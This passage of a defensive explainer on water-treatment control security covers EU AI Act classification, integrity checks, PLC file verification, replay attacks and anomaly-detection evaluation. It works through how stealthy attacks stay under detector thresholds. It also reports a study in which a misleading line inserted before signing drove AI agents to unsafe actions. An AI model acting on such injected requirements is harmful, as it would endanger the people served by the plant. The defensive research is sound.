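The cloud service's place in the table is less obvious, because in the minimal cut sets an attacker who controls it also has to defeat the limit and the trip. But with a higher set-point, a smaller sensor error is enough to cause the loss. If the sensor has drifted to read 2.1 mg/L too low, the water settles at 3.3 mg/L with the usual set-point and at 4.1 mg/L with the highest set-point the PLC accepts, and the trip does not activate. Such a large drift ought to show up in a hand sample, so an owner who takes one every day may reasonably give the cloud service a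 lower priority than the sensor.

The owner has to repeat the test for each loss. When the loss is water with too little chlorine, the cloud service may be high-risk on its own, because it can hold the set-point at 0.5 mg/L when dirty incoming water needs more.

### What "high-risk" means in EU law

In the EU's AI Act, "high-risk" is a legal category that covers only AI systems, so it doesn't apply to the sensor, the PLC or the pump, however much harm they could do. According to the European Commission's draft guidelines, an AI system can be high-risk because it is a product, or a safety component of a product, under certain EU product laws, or because of what people use it for. Those uses include safety components in the supply of water, gas, heating and electricity, where the Commission says a failure could endanger lives.

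Whether the waterworks' cloud model qualifies depends on the definition of a safety component, which the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) changed in July. A component now counts as one if it is intended to prevent or reduce risks to health, safety or property, or if its failure endangers them. AI used solely for non-safety aspects of performance optimisation or convenience does not count, unless its failure would endanger health and safety.

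The exception for dangerous failures seems to apply to the model, because chlorine kills pathogens and customers could become ill if the model's dose is too low. A provider that markets the model as a way to save chlorine might argue that it only optimises performance, and there is some room for that argument. *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight*, by the law firm McCann FitzGerald, describes the draft guidelines as "a narrow gateway" with several conditions, beginning with intended use as a safety component. The owner should get the provider's classification and reasons in writing.

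Article 15, as published on artificialintelligenceact.eu, requires providers to ensure that high-risk systems have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity and perform consistently throughout their lives. The systems must also resist outsiders' attempts to alter their use, outputs or performance. The text, which the German data-protection firm DATUREX reprints, calls for measures, where appropriate, against poisoned training data, poisoned pre-trained components, inputs designed to cause mistakes, attacks on confidentiality and flaws in the model. The 2026 amendments did not change this article.

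Article 15 sets no numerical standard, so a threat model can help show what is "appropriate" for a particular plant. Complying with Article 15 wouldn't protect the waterworks from its worst weaknesses, because even if a provider made the model perfectly resistant to false readings, the PLC would still overdose the water in response to one.

These duties do not apply yet. The amendments moved the start from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as water supply, and set 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), with a timeline updated in October 2026, confirms that the Act takes full effect only in 2028. A system already on the market before the relevant date falls under the rules only if its design later changes significantly. However, providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030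 even if the design does not change, which could matter to a city-run waterworks.

The amendments exempt AI in machinery from most of the AI Act's direct requirements and require the Commission to add equivalent ones to the Machinery Regulation, to apply by 2 August 2028. EUROGIP, a French workplace-safety organisation, says a manufacturer should in principle no longer need separate assessments under both laws. This matters more to makers of factory robots than to a waterworks. The Machinery Regulation is due to apply from 20 January 2027 and requires control systems, with or without AI, to withstand reasonably foreseeable malicious attempts to create a hazard.

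For the waterworks' PLC, the more relevant law is the Cyber Resilience Act, which covers hardware and software products that connect to other devices or networks. As adopted in 2024, it requires manufacturers to report actively exploited vulnerabilities from 11 September 2026. From 11 December 2027, they must also design products securely and fix vulnerabilities throughout a support period. The design rules don't apply to products sold before that date unless someone substantially modifies them. The owner of a ten-year-old PLC will therefore benefit little from these rules until replacing it.

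## Integrity checks

An integrity check tests whether data, code or a model is unchanged and comes from its stated source. At the waterworks, such a check can detect an altered project file or a chlorine reading that somebody changed on the network, but not a reading that was already false when it left the sensor.

Suppose the water contains 3.5 mg/L of chlorine, but interference at the probe makes the sensor measure 0.9 mg/L. The sensor timestamps the reading, signs it with its secret key and sends it to the PLC. The PLC checks the signature, which confirms that the message came from the chlorine sensor and wasn't altered on the way. The reading is authentic but too low, so the PLC adds more chlorine. A longer key or a stronger signature wouldn't prevent this, because the error occurred before the sensor signed the message.

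### Five checks and what a pass proves

A hash function turns a file of any size into a short value of fixed length. With SHA-256, a common choice, the value has 256 bits, and changing a single digit in the file changes about half of them. Nobody knows a practical way to construct a second file with the same hash. An engineer who writes down the hash of the waterworks' project file can therefore check a year later whether the file has changed. A hash stored next to the file doesn't protect against an intruder who can replace both.

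A message authentication code (MAC) uses a secret key *k*, which the sender and receiver share. The sender calculates a tag *t* = MAC(*k*, *m*) from the key and the message *m*. The receiver repeats the calculation and accepts the message only if the tags match. Anyone who can check a tag can also make one, so if 200 plants share one key with their cloud provider, any of them could forge set-points for the others.

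A digital signature avoids this by using two keys, a private key for signing and a public key that can only be used for checking. A manufacturer can therefore let every customer verify its firmware (the built-in software that runs a device) without letting any of them sign a new version. Signatures take more computation than MACs and make messages longer.

Secure boot uses signatures to check a device's software as the device starts. Code that the manufacturer fixed in the chip checks the first program before running it, and each program then checks the next one in the same way.

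Remote attestation lets another computer check a device while it is running. *On the Verification of Control Flow Attestation Evidence* (2024) describes the steps: the verifier sends a challenge, the device calculates a measurement over the challenge and its program memory, and the verifier compares the answer with the expected value. *Towards Quantum-Resistant Trusted Computing* (2026) describes a version in which the device signs the measurements together with a nonce, a number used only once. The nonce stops a compromised device from sending an answer recorded before it was compromised.

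| Check | What a pass proves | What can still be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Hash | The file matches the one that somebody hashed earlier | The earlier file may have been malicious |
| MAC | A holder of the shared key made this message | The content may be false, or the key stolen |
| Digital signature | A holder of the private key signed this content | The signer may have been deceived or compromised |
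| Secure boot | The device started with software the manufacturer signed | An intruder may have changed it since, or the signed software may have a flaw |
| Remote attestation | The measured memory held the expected software when the device answered | The unmeasured parts, and whatever happens afterwards |

### Sensor firmware

A basic chlorine probe produces only a small electrical signal, but the unit that converts it into mg/L often contains a microcontroller, a simple computer on one chip. *Towards Remotely Verifiable Software Integrity in Resource-Constrained IoT Devices* (2024) points out that an attacker who modifies a microcontroller's software can forge readings or make the device report actions it never took. Secure boot would reject the modified software at the next restart, and attestation could expose it sooner.

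Attackers can get past an ordinary attestation check with code reuse, in which they exploit a flaw to run pieces of the genuine program in the wrong order. The stored program doesn't change, so its hash is still correct. Control-flow attestation counters this by also reporting the sequence of instructions that the device executed, and data-flow attestation covers attacks that corrupt only the program's data. Both produce more evidence to send and check, which is a burden for a cheap sensor.

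Attestation can also be slow on controllers, particularly with post-quantum signatures, which should withstand attacks by quantum computers. A PLC installed today may still be running in the 2040s, so its buyer has some reason to want them. *AMORT-V1* (Das, Agendia and colleagues, 2026) cites measurements on OpenPLC, an open-source controller, in which post-quantum signing took 88–99% of the time between request and answer. The paper's protocol puts a fast MAC on each report and signs only a periodic summary. This cut the controller's overhead by a factor of 90, or 878 when the controller also had to save its records permanently. The result suggests that the heavy overhead comes from signing each report individually rather than from attestation itself, though a small utility is unlikely to find this protocol in a product soon.

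### Measurements in transit

A MAC or signature on each reading would stop false data injection between the sensor and the PLC, provided the attacker doesn't have the key. Whether the owner can use one depends largely on the wiring. *Secure Deployment of Industrial Communication Protocols* (2026) is a review by FieldComm Group, ODVA, OPC Foundation and PI of their own protocols. The four protocols that run over Ethernet (EtherNet/IP, HART-IP, OPC UA and PROFINET) all have defined ways to authenticate devices and protect data. The older connections that link many sensors to controllers, such as HART, PROFIBUS and DeviceNet, have none.

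Delay is a weaker objection to integrity checks than operators tend to assume. Beuster, Doebbert and Scholl (2026), in *Converging Safety and Security*, built a chain from a wireless sensor to a PLC and timed 10,000 cycles in each configuration. Adding a MAC raised the average delay on the wireless sensor link from 1.50 to 1.86 ms. Protection added no measurable delay on the wired Ethernet link between the gateway and the PLC, and about 4 ms to an existing 27 ms on a private 5G network. These delays would not matter to a waterworks that reads its sensor once a minute. However, some power-grid protection messages have to arrive within 3 ms, and an old processor may take much longer to do the calculation than the devices in this test.

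Message size caused more trouble. The wireless link, which had an unusually short cycle of 5 ms, could serve eight sensors per radio track without protection, four with an ordinary safety header that used no cryptography, and two with both the header and a MAC. The MAC therefore accounted only for the drop from four to two, although Beuster and colleagues summarise the whole drop as the effect of security.

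Adoption of secure protocols has been poor. For *Missed Opportunities*, Dahlmanns, Lohmöller and colleagues (2022) scanned the internet in 2021 for ten industrial protocols and found 967,551 systems. Only 6.5% offered TLS, the protocol that also secures websites, and among systems using traditional industrial protocols only 0.4% did. Of the systems with TLS, 42% had security deficits such as outdated versions or missing access control, so only about 3.8% of the total had TLS without those deficits. The scan is five years old and doesn't cover well-isolated plants, since it could find only equipment exposed to the internet. But MeriTalk reports that in February 2026 CISA said a variety of barriers had prevented wide adoption of protocols available "for over two decades".

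CISA interviewed operators in water, energy and other sectors to find out why secure protocols for operational technology (OT) have been slow to catch on. According to Help Net Security's *Why secure OT protocols still struggle to catch on*, upgrading a component to support secure communication can cost as much as the original component. Many operators also assumed that security meant encrypting everything, which would make faults harder to trace. Signing without encryption leaves the readings visible to the staff who monitor them, and it is enough for the waterworks because its chlorine level doesn't need to be kept secret.

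Operators also worried about certificates, the digital documents that link a public key to a device and expire after a set period. If the chlorine sensor's certificate expires and the PLC starts rejecting its readings, the trip has no readings to act on. A buyers' guide from the FBI and other agencies recommends products that raise an alarm when a certificate fails but let critical processes continue. That is a sensible compromise for a sensor, as long as somebody responds to the alarm. Ignoring expiry permanently would let an attacker use an old stolen key for years.

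### The PLC project file

The 2026 intruders changed project files on working controllers, so an owner who suspects an intrusion has to find out what the PLC is actually running. The July update of *Iranian-Affiliated Cyber Actors Exploit Programmable Logic Controllers Across US Critical Infrastructure*, advisory AA26-097A, recommends the vendor's integrity-checking tools together with a visual comparison against known good logic. At the waterworks, the work could go like this:

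1. **Disconnect the PLC from the internet**, so that nobody can change the program remotely during the check. The gateway's path for set-points can wait too.
2. **Compare the running logic.** The engineer reads the program out of the PLC itself, using a clean computer, and compares it with a trusted copy. The trusted copy is the file that the engineer approved in March after testing the trip, stored offline since then.
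3. **Compare the reusable blocks.** The main program can look perfect even when an intruder has changed one of them.
4. **Compare the input and output settings.** These determine how the PLC interprets each electrical signal.
5. **Verify the backup before restoring it.** The latest backup dates from Sunday and includes a legitimate change made in May. If the intruder arrived on Friday, it also includes the intruder's logic. Every difference between the backup and the March file needs a matching work order.
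6. **Load the verified file, read it back and compare it again.**
7. **Lock the controller in run mode**, using the physical switch that prevents remote changes to the program.

The input settings are easy to overlook because they contain no logic. Suppose the probe's current rises from 4 mA at zero chlorine to 20 mA at 10 mg/L. The PLC calculates the concentration from the current *I* as

(*I* − 4) / 16 × 10 mg/L,

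so 9.6 mA means 3.5 mg/L. If an intruder changes the top of the range from 10 to 2.5 mg/L, the same current gives a reading of 0.875 mg/L. Even at 20 mA the PLC reads only 2.5, so the trip at 3.0 mg/L can never activate, although every rung of the program is correct.

Hashing the whole file is a quick first test, but it can raise false alarms. If the saved file includes current values, the hash changes whenever the cloud service sends a new set-point. A vendor's comparison tool may be able to separate the logic from the values. Somebody then has to check the values too, because they may include alarm limits.

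The order matters most in the last steps, where the owner compares the program and then turns the switch to run. Suppose the owner reads the warning on Monday, turns the switch to run at once and leaves the comparison until Friday. The switch now keeps the intruder out, but it also preserves the program the intruder loaded last week, which lacks the trip. Staff see a locked controller and think it is safe. The detailed instructions in AA26-097A warn that changing modes "will lock in the current project file" and tell owners to validate it first. The summary at the front of the advisory omits validation when it tells owners of Rockwell controllers to put the switch in the run position, so a hurried reader could easily lock in the file before validating it.

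Locking first can be undone, since a person at the cabinet can turn the switch back. If the owner can't disconnect the PLC, locking it may be better than leaving it open for another four days. But everyone then has to treat the program as suspect until the comparison is complete, and someone has to monitor the chlorine by taking samples by hand in the meantime.

Even in run mode, the PLC has to keep accepting set-points from the cloud, so the switch can't block every message that changes a value. The engineer also has to read the program through the PLC's own firmware, which can be upgraded from a memory card or over a network (López-Morales, Rubio-Medrano and colleagues, 2024, *SoK: Security of Programmable Logic Controllers*). An attacker who replaced the firmware could make the PLC run an altered program and return a clean copy to the engineer. Secure boot would make that much harder,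 but many older PLCs don't have it.

Controllers without a physical switch rely on software to keep strangers from reprogramming them, and attackers have defeated such protection. SecurityWeek's *Rockwell Vulnerability Allowing Remote ICS Hacking Exploited in Attacks* describes a flaw in several families of Logix controllers and their programming software. The equipment did not protect a cryptographic key well enough, and a remote attacker could exploit this without a login. According to SecurityWeek, the security company Claroty reported the flaw to Rockwell in 2019, and Rockwell announced mitigations in 2021. CISA added the flaw to its list of those under active exploitation on 5 March 2026, according to MITRE's *CVE-2021-22681*, so some owners evidently still had vulnerable controllers five years after the public warning.

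### Model weights

A model's weights are the numbers it learned in training, and they determine its outputs. Signing them works much like signing firmware. *Sentry* (2025) describes Sigstore, a system that links a signature to the signer's online identity and records it in a log that users consult when they check the file. Passing this check shows that the weights are the ones the publisher signed, but not that the model's chlorine doses are safe.

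By 2026 publishers had started signing models, but users had made less progress in checking the signatures. The chip maker NVIDIA signs the models in its catalogue, according to *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving* (2026), but checking those signatures when a server downloads a model is still a manual step. Red Hat ships a tool that can check them automatically. Until a provider turns on such a tool, a tampered model can go into service with an invalid signature if no one checks it manually.

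Publishers may also sign only the weights and leave out other files that affect the model's behaviour. *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* (2026) studied attacks through templates and settings, which people often change after the weights are signed. At the waterworks, a small settings file might specify whether chlorine readings arrive in mg/L or µg/L. Altering it could ruin every decision while the weights still passed their signature check. Signing the whole package and checking it at run time prevents this attack, but every small edit then requires a new signature.

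Compressing a model creates another gap, because the original publisher's signature doesn't cover the compressed file. Quantization, a form of compression often done by a third party, stores each weight with fewer bits so that the model can run on a cheaper computer. *What You Sign Is Not What You Run* (Liu and Tsai, 2026) examined 198 of the most-downloaded repositories of models in one popular compressed format. None recorded all the information an outsider would need to repeat the compression and get an identical file.

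Liu and Tsai tried to reproduce eight compressed model files from four repositories. They reproduced seven of them bit for bit on a common type of processor, once they had two details that the publishers had left out: a compiler setting and the exact recipe for each part of the model. Without an exact match, a verifier has to tolerate small differences, which can include tampering. In their tests, changes to up to about 0.2% of the weights could pass as harmless variation, and their statistical test missed a carefully targeted edit. Even an exact match offers no protection if the original weights were malicious.

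These results concern language models that people download. The waterworks never receives its model's weights, so the owner can't hash them. The provider could send the hash of the current model with each set-point, which would reveal an unannounced update. But an intruder who controlled the provider's computers could run a new model and still send the old hash, unless special hardware signed a statement of which program had run.

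### Training data

A valid signature on training records shows that nobody has changed them since they were signed, but it does not detect false records that an attacker added before then.

The waterworks can at least protect its own records from later changes with a hash chain. Each night, a computer calculates

*h*ₙ = H(*h*ₙ₋₁, day *n*'s readings),

where H is the hash function and *h*ₙ₋₁ is the previous night's result. If an intruder alters a reading from last Tuesday, Tuesday's hash no longer matches, and neither does any later one. The owner needs to keep only the latest value somewhere the intruder can't reach, such as a notebook. Readings that passed through an altered PLC would enter the chain as faithfully as true ones, so the chain is useful mainly for showing that nobody has rewritten the past.

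Linking the data to the finished model is much harder. *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models* (2025) says that current approaches lack an efficient way to prove cryptographically which data produced a given model. Repeating the training would be one test, but it is expensive and may not give identical weights. *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* (2026) found that only 7.1% of 1.9 million models on Hugging Face, a large model-sharing site, even declared a training dataset in the page's metadata.

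For now, the owner has to rely on controlling who can access the records. CISA and its partners advise owners to find out where their training data is stored, keep it under the organisation's control and manage who can view or modify it. A waterworks could let its cloud provider add new readings but not edit old ones.

### Cloud commands and replay

A MAC on each set-point stops an intruder on the network from forging one, but not from recording a genuine message and resending it later, which is called a replay attack. Suppose the cloud service sent a set-point of 2.0 mg/L last Tuesday, when the incoming water was dirty. Today the water is clean and 1.0 mg/L is enough. If the intruder resends Tuesday's message, its tag is still correct, because neither the key nor the message has changed.

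The remedy is to put a counter and a timestamp inside the message, where the MAC protects them. If Tuesday's message was number 5,000 and the service sends 96 a day, the PLC will have accepted number 5,672 a week later. It will then reject anything numbered 5,672 or lower.

A counter alone does not protect against delayed messages. If an intruder intercepts message 5,673, blocks everything after it and delivers it six hours later, the PLC will accept it because its number is still higher than the last one accepted. A time stamp lets the PLC reject messages more than two minutes old, but without a counter, an intruder could still repeat a message within those two minutes. Repeating a set-point does nothing, since the target is still 2.0 mg/L, but repeating a command to add 100 g of chlorine doubles the dose. Using both a counter and a time stamp is safer, and including a plant number stops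 an attacker from sending one customer's set-point to another customer with the same key.

The PLC has to keep its counter through a power cut, or a restart will make old messages acceptable again. It also needs a clock that an intruder can't set back.

Secure connections such as TLS number their messages automatically, but convenience features can make replay possible again. *QUIC-TRIP* (2026), which tests protected links for electricity substations, notes that setting up a session can take several seconds. The latest version of TLS can resume a session faster by sending data in the first message, but engineers generally avoid this option for security reasons, mainly because an attacker can replay that message. The waterworks has 15 minutes between set-points, so it can tolerate the slower start.

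None of this helps when the command is wrong before the service signs it. *Signed but Not Safe* (2026) tested this problem with teams of AI agents. One agent extracted a task's requirements into a list, and a signature protected the list on its way to the other agents. When the researchers inserted a misleading line before the signing, the share of runs ending in an unsafe action rose from 11.1% to 63.9% for one open model, gpt-oss-20b. The line had corrupted every list, but every signature was valid. Unsigned lists led to unsafe actions in 80.6% of runs, but they contained the same corrupted requirements, so the researchers attributed the difference to variation in how the agents responded. They recommend taking requirements only from authenticated sources, or having someone confirm the list before it is signed. For a cloud service that reads operators' notes, this means checking who wrote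 a note before the model acts on it.

### Old equipment

The usual objection to these checks is that old equipment can't support them. Richard Groome of the security company e2e-assure argues in Industrial News' *CISA flags OT comms barriers for operators* (2026) that many sites can't add cryptography safely and will need monitoring and layered controls. His company has a commercial interest, but he is right about much of the equipment. The secure version of Modbus, one of the most widely used industrial protocols, appeared only in 2018, and a PLC from 2012 may never support it.

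A gateway can provide the protection for the old device. The device speaks its insecure protocol over a short, isolated connection to the gateway, which authenticates and protects everything it passes on. *Secure Data Bridging in Industry 4.0* (Sain, Rosenstatter and colleagues, 2026) describes a gateway built in a test network, where a small computer imitated an insecure Modbus temperature controller. Data crossed the whole path in less than 2.6 ms, of which the gateway's own processing took an average of 0.02 ms, so delay is clearly not a reason to reject a gateway. The machines in the network were simulated, however, so the test provides little evidence about reliability over ten years in a damp pumping station.

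Readings are protected only from the gateway onward, so if an attacker changes one on the old cable between the sensor and the gateway, the gateway will sign the false value. The four industry bodies therefore want these unprotected connections kept small and behind locked doors. At the waterworks, the PLC and the gateway might share one cabinet, with the probe's cable in a metal pipe.

Comparison needs even less from the old PLC, because a separate computer can read out its program every night and compare it with the trusted copy without any new software on the controller. But at the waterworks an overdose can reach 4.0 mg/L in 56 minutes, so a nightly comparison might not find the altered file until many hours after customers had drunk the water. Comparing every ten minutes would be fast enough in principle, if the old controller could handle the extra traffic.

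Passive monitoring can raise the alarm sooner. A computer that receives network traffic but sends none can't disturb the PLC, and it can look for commands that modify a program or change a controller's operating mode, as AA26-097A also recommends. An alert at the moment of the change would leave most of the 56 minutes for somebody to stop the pump, if the utility has anyone on duty to receive it. Passive monitoring would miss a change made through a cable plugged directly into the controller, so the nightly comparison is still worth running.

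## Anomaly detection

Anomaly detection uses a computer to predict how a physical process should behave, compare the prediction with the measurements and raise an alarm when they disagree. This can reveal a false chlorine reading that carries a valid signature, or false numbers that an intruder makes an altered PLC send to operators, because the water still follows the laws of physics.

### Residual tests

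The tank at the waterworks has a floor area of 100 m². With 300 m³/h flowing in and 240 m³/h flowing out, it gains 60 m³ an hour, or 1 m³ a minute, so the level should rise by 1 cm a minute. In general, the predicted level is

*ŷ*(*k*) = *y*(*k* − 1) + (inflow − outflow) × time step / area,

where *y*(*k* − 1) is the last level the sensor reported. The residual is the difference between the new reading and the prediction, *r*(*k*) = *y*(*k*) − *ŷ*(*k*). If the sensor reported 200 cm a minute ago and reports 197 cm now, the prediction was 201 cm and the residual is −4 cm.

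The examples here ignore noise. In a real plant, ripples and slightly inaccurate flow meters mean the residual is rarely zero, so the owner has to choose how large a residual should raise an alarm.

The threshold test raises an alarm whenever |*r*| exceeds a fixed limit. It catches sudden jumps but checks each residual separately, so a residual just under the limit passes no matter how often it recurs.

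The chi-squared test handles several measurements together. It puts the residuals in a vector *r*, and their normal variances and correlations in a matrix Σ, and calculates

*g* = *r*ᵀ Σ⁻¹ *r*.

Suppose the tank has two level sensors, each with an error standard deviation of 1 cm. Their errors have a correlation of 0.9 because ripples affect both sensors. *g* is about 4 if both sensors read 2 cm too high, but 80 if one reads 2 cm too high and the other 2 cm too low. For normally distributed errors, an alarm limit of 13.8 gives a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, so only the second case raises an alarm, although each sensor is off by 2 cm in both cases.

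The cumulative sum, or CUSUM, adds up small deviations over time:

*S*(*k*) = max(0, *S*(*k* − 1) + |*r*(*k*)| − *b*), with an alarm when *S* exceeds *T*.

The allowance *b* stops ordinary noise from building up. With *b* = 1.5 cm and *T* = 10 cm, a steady residual of 4 cm adds 2.5 cm to *S* at every reading. *S* rises from 0 to 10 cm over four readings, and the fifth takes it to 12.5 cm, which exceeds *T* and raises the alarm. A threshold test with a limit of 5 cm would never raise an alarm for this residual.

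### Staying below the alarm

A steady residual of 1.5 cm adds nothing to *S*, so it never raises an alarm. Because each prediction starts from the last reported level, the errors build up. After an hour the reading is 60 × 1.5 = 90 cm too low. The true level has risen by 60 cm while the reported level has fallen by 30 cm, and a PLC that relies on the sensor will keep filling the tank.

This is a stealthy attack, one that keeps the residuals below the detector's alarm threshold. An attacker who knows the settings can shift the reading slightly further by using up *T* at the start. The first false reading can be off by 11.5 cm, which brings *S* to exactly 10, and each of the next 59 can add 1.5 cm, for a total of 100 cm. Against a threshold test with a limit of 4 cm, the same attacker could shift the reading by 4 cm every minute, or 240 cm in an hour.

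If an attacker can always evade detection, every detector has a detection rate of zero, so the rate can't be used to compare them. *Limiting the Impact of Stealthy Attacks on Industrial Control Systems* (Urbina, Giraldo and colleagues, 2016) proposes measuring how far an undetected attacker can push the process per unit of time, and plotting that against the expected time between false alarms. The better detector allows less deviation at the same false alarm rate.

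They tried this on SWaT, a small but real water treatment plant at a university in Singapore. The inlet to one of its tanks shuts when the water reaches 0.8 m, and the tank overflows at 1.1 m, so an attacker must make the level reading more than 0.3 m too low to spill water. They ran 20 undetected attacks averaging 40 minutes each. With a threshold test, the attacker could spill a lot of water unless the limit was so tight that false alarms became frequent. With a cumulative sum, the owner could prevent a spill with one false alarm every 170 minutes.

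Urbina and colleagues call that number of false alarms tolerable, which is generous, because it comes to more than eight a day for a single tank. They estimated it from eight hours of normal operation, so the estimate is based on only about three alarms. The comparison between the two tests is better supported, since the cumulative sum also did better on data from a large working water utility and in simulations of a power grid. Yet most of the earlier studies that Urbina and colleagues reviewed had used tests without memory.

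The quality of the model also matters. In another part of SWaT, the attacker tried to lower the water's pH below 5, which is acidic enough to damage filters. This took less than three minutes against a simple linear model and more than five against a detailed nonlinear one. None of the models tested could keep the pH above 5 indefinitely.

An owner can shorten a stealthy attack on the tank by predicting its level from the last hand measurement and the total flows since then, instead of starting each prediction from the last reported level. A drift of 1.5 cm a minute then gives residuals of 1.5, 3, 4.5, 6 and 7.5 cm, and the cumulative sum passes 10 at the fifth reading. But an inflow meter that reads 1% too high would add an error of 3 cm an hour, or 72 cm a day, to the prediction, so somebody has to keep measuring the tank by hand.

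The same approach helps with chlorine. If the detector allows a residual of 0.02 mg/L a minute, an attacker can build up the necessary error of 2.8 mg/L in 140 minutes without raising an alarm. But the plant's chlorine consumption would reveal the attack. At an outflow of 240 m³/h, keeping the water at 1.2 mg/L takes 288 g of chlorine an hour, and keeping it at 4.0 mg/L takes 960 g (ignoring decay in the tank). A scale under the chlorine drum would show the difference, provided its reading doesn't pass through the same PLC.

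That proviso applies to every test in this section. As Urbina and colleagues point out, an attacker who controls all the sensors and actuators can report exactly the readings the model predicts while driving the process into any state. An intruder who has rewritten the waterworks' PLC has nearly the same power if the detector gets its data from the PLC. Wiring the detector directly to the sensors avoids this.

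### Physical watermarking

An attacker can easily keep residuals small by replaying sensor readings recorded during normal operation, as Stuxnet did. Physical watermarking defends against this kind of replay. The controller adds a small, secret random signal to its commands, and the detector checks whether the measurements respond to it.

Suppose the PLC randomly raises or lowers the tank's inflow by 30 m³/h each minute. The level then rises by 1.5 or 0.5 cm instead of 1 cm. A truthful sensor follows today's pattern, but a recording follows the pattern from the day somebody made it. *On the invariance of risk-sensitive LQR gain under input randomization* shows the effect in a formula. The 2026 paper writes the residual as

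*r*(*t* + 1) = *z*(*t* + 1) − *A z*(*t*) − *B*(*u*(*t*) + *e*(*t*)),

where *z* is the reported state, *u* the ordinary command and *e* the secret signal, while *A* and *B* describe the process. Truthful measurements contain the term *B e*(*t*), which cancels out. Replayed ones don't, so the residual becomes correlated with the secret signal.

In the tank, a replay makes the residual average 0.5 cm too low after each increase in inflow and 0.5 cm too high after each decrease. If everything else makes the residual vary by 1 cm, the average over 100 readings is accurate to about 0.1 cm, so the 0.5 cm shift is clear. Collecting 100 readings takes an hour and 40 minutes, longer than the pump needs to raise the chlorine to 4.0 mg/L. Doubling the secret signal to 60 m³/h cuts the time to 25 minutes, but then the inflow jumps up or down by a fifth every minute.

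The main drawback of watermarking is that a stronger signal, though easier to detect, makes control worse. *Grounds for Suspicion* (2021) warns that this trade-off may be unacceptable in safety-critical systems. Recent work tries to reduce the loss of performance or at least calculate it. The method in *A Nonlinear Incremental Approach for Replay Attack Detection* (2026) adds the signal to an existing controller without redesigning it and estimates the resulting loss. For controllers that rely on camera images, *Dynamic Watermarking and Action-Conditioned Latent Dynamics for Secure Vision-Based Controllers* (2026) includes a safety penalty in the choice of signal. When an attack seems likely enough, its system switches to a controller that doesn't use the images.

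Watermarking also detects only some attacks. A chlorine probe that always reads 2.8 mg/L too low still responds to every change in the dose, so the secret signal shows up in its readings as usual. And if the PLC generates the signal, an intruder who has taken over the PLC knows it.

### Detectors that learn from data

Writing equations for a tank is easy, but few people could write them for a plant with a hundred interacting signals, so learned detectors infer normal behaviour from past records. Principal component analysis (PCA), a statistical method that process engineers have used for decades, finds the combinations of readings that usually move together and flags readings that don't fit. An autoencoder is a neural network that compresses the readings and reconstructs them, and a large reconstruction error suggests an anomaly. Other networks predict the next readings from the previous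 ones.

Researchers mostly test these methods on three datasets, whose sizes *System-aware contextual digital twin for ICS anomaly diagnosis* (2026) lists.

| Dataset | Process | Signals | Test readings under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWaT | Small water treatment plant | 51 | 12.1% |
| WADI | Small water distribution network | 123 | 5.8% |
| HAI | Boiler, turbine and water treatment, with simulated power generation | 86 | 4.0% |

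SWaT has versions from 2015 to 2020, but researchers still use the 2015 one most, according to *DKD-KAN* (2026). They have had eleven years to become familiar with its particular attacks, which may partly explain good results on it.

The usual score is F1, which combines precision (the share of alarms that are correct) with recall (the share of attack readings that the detector flags):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

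*Cyber-Physical Systems Security* (2025), a review, reports two methods that score above 0.97 on both SWaT and WADI (a perfect score is 1). The new detector in *Information-Theoretic Digital Twins for Stealthy Attack Detection in Industrial Control Systems* (2026) scores 0.832 on SWaT and 0.615 on WADI. Three of the 15 attacks in WADI are smaller than the normal noise.

Scores from different papers are hard to compare, even for one method on one dataset. On SWaT, PCA scores 0.88 in the 2025 review, 0.81 in *Robustness of Anomaly Detection Models for Industrial Control Systems* (a 2026 comparison by Ozbek, Ojo and colleagues), 0.65 in *Information-Theoretic Digital Twins*, and 0.35 in *Rethinking the Unsupervised Paradigm in Time Series Anomaly Detection* (2025). Researchers differ in how they prepare the data, choose thresholds and count successes, and these choices can affect the score more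 than the choice of detector. A vendor's claim that its product beats PCA is therefore unreliable unless the vendor ran both under the same rules.

Ozbek and colleagues ran eleven detectors under broadly similar rules. A neural network that reconstructs sequences of readings did best, with an F1 of 0.881, but it took 140 seconds to train on powerful hardware, while PCA took 1.5 seconds to reach 0.813. The researchers also used labelled attacks to set each detector's threshold, and a plant that has never been attacked has no such data.

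### How point adjustment inflates scores

Many papers apply point adjustment before calculating F1. If a detector flags a single reading during an attack, point adjustment counts every reading in that attack as correctly flagged. This has some merit, since one alarm may be enough to send an operator to look, but it also gives detectors credit for unrelated alarms that happen to occur during the attack.

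Suppose a dataset of 100,000 readings includes 12 attacks, each lasting 1,000 readings. A detector that flags 1% of readings at random raises about 880 false alarms and flags about 120 attack readings, so its precision is 12%, its recall is 1% and its F1 is 0.02. Point adjustment counts every reading in an attack as detected if at least one is flagged. The chance that the detector flags nothing in a given attack is 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or less than one in 20,000, so after point adjustment it almost certainly gets credit for all 12,000 attack readings. Its precision rises to 93%, its recall to 100% and its F1 to 0.96.

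*Towards a Rigorous Evaluation of Time-Series Anomaly Detection* (Kim, Choi and colleagues, 2022) found the same thing on real benchmarks. With point adjustment, random anomaly scores reached 0.969 on SWaT, beating all seven published methods in the comparison, the best of which reached 0.935. Without the adjustment, random scores reached 0.216, about what a detector would get by flagging every reading.

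A neural network with random, untrained weights scored 0.789 on SWaT without point adjustment, about the same as several trained ones. Some attacks push readings so far from normal that a detector can flag them by their size alone. One of the seven methods beat the untrained network on four of the five datasets, but the other six each beat it on only one.

Kim and colleagues suggest adjusting only those attacks in which the detector flags more than a chosen percentage of readings. Other researchers have proposed new metrics, with mixed results. *Rethinking the Unsupervised Paradigm* reports that random scores on SWaT get 69 out of 100 on one of these metrics, affiliation-F1, while PCA gets 61.5. In *Did We Actually Fix It?*, Lyu (2026) tested the new metrics with random detectors and found that none was easy to fool on a single run. However, affiliation-F1 became easy to fool if researchers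 tried three random detectors and reported only the best. Metrics based on precision and recall were much harder to fool this way.

Subtracting the score that chance would give makes a result easier to interpret, and *Toward a Scalable and Adaptive Evaluation Measure for Time Series Anomaly Detection* (2026) builds this into its metric. On SWaT, an autoencoder's affiliation-F1 of 76 is only 7 points above a random detector's 69, which is less than a quarter of the 31 points between the random detector and a perfect score.

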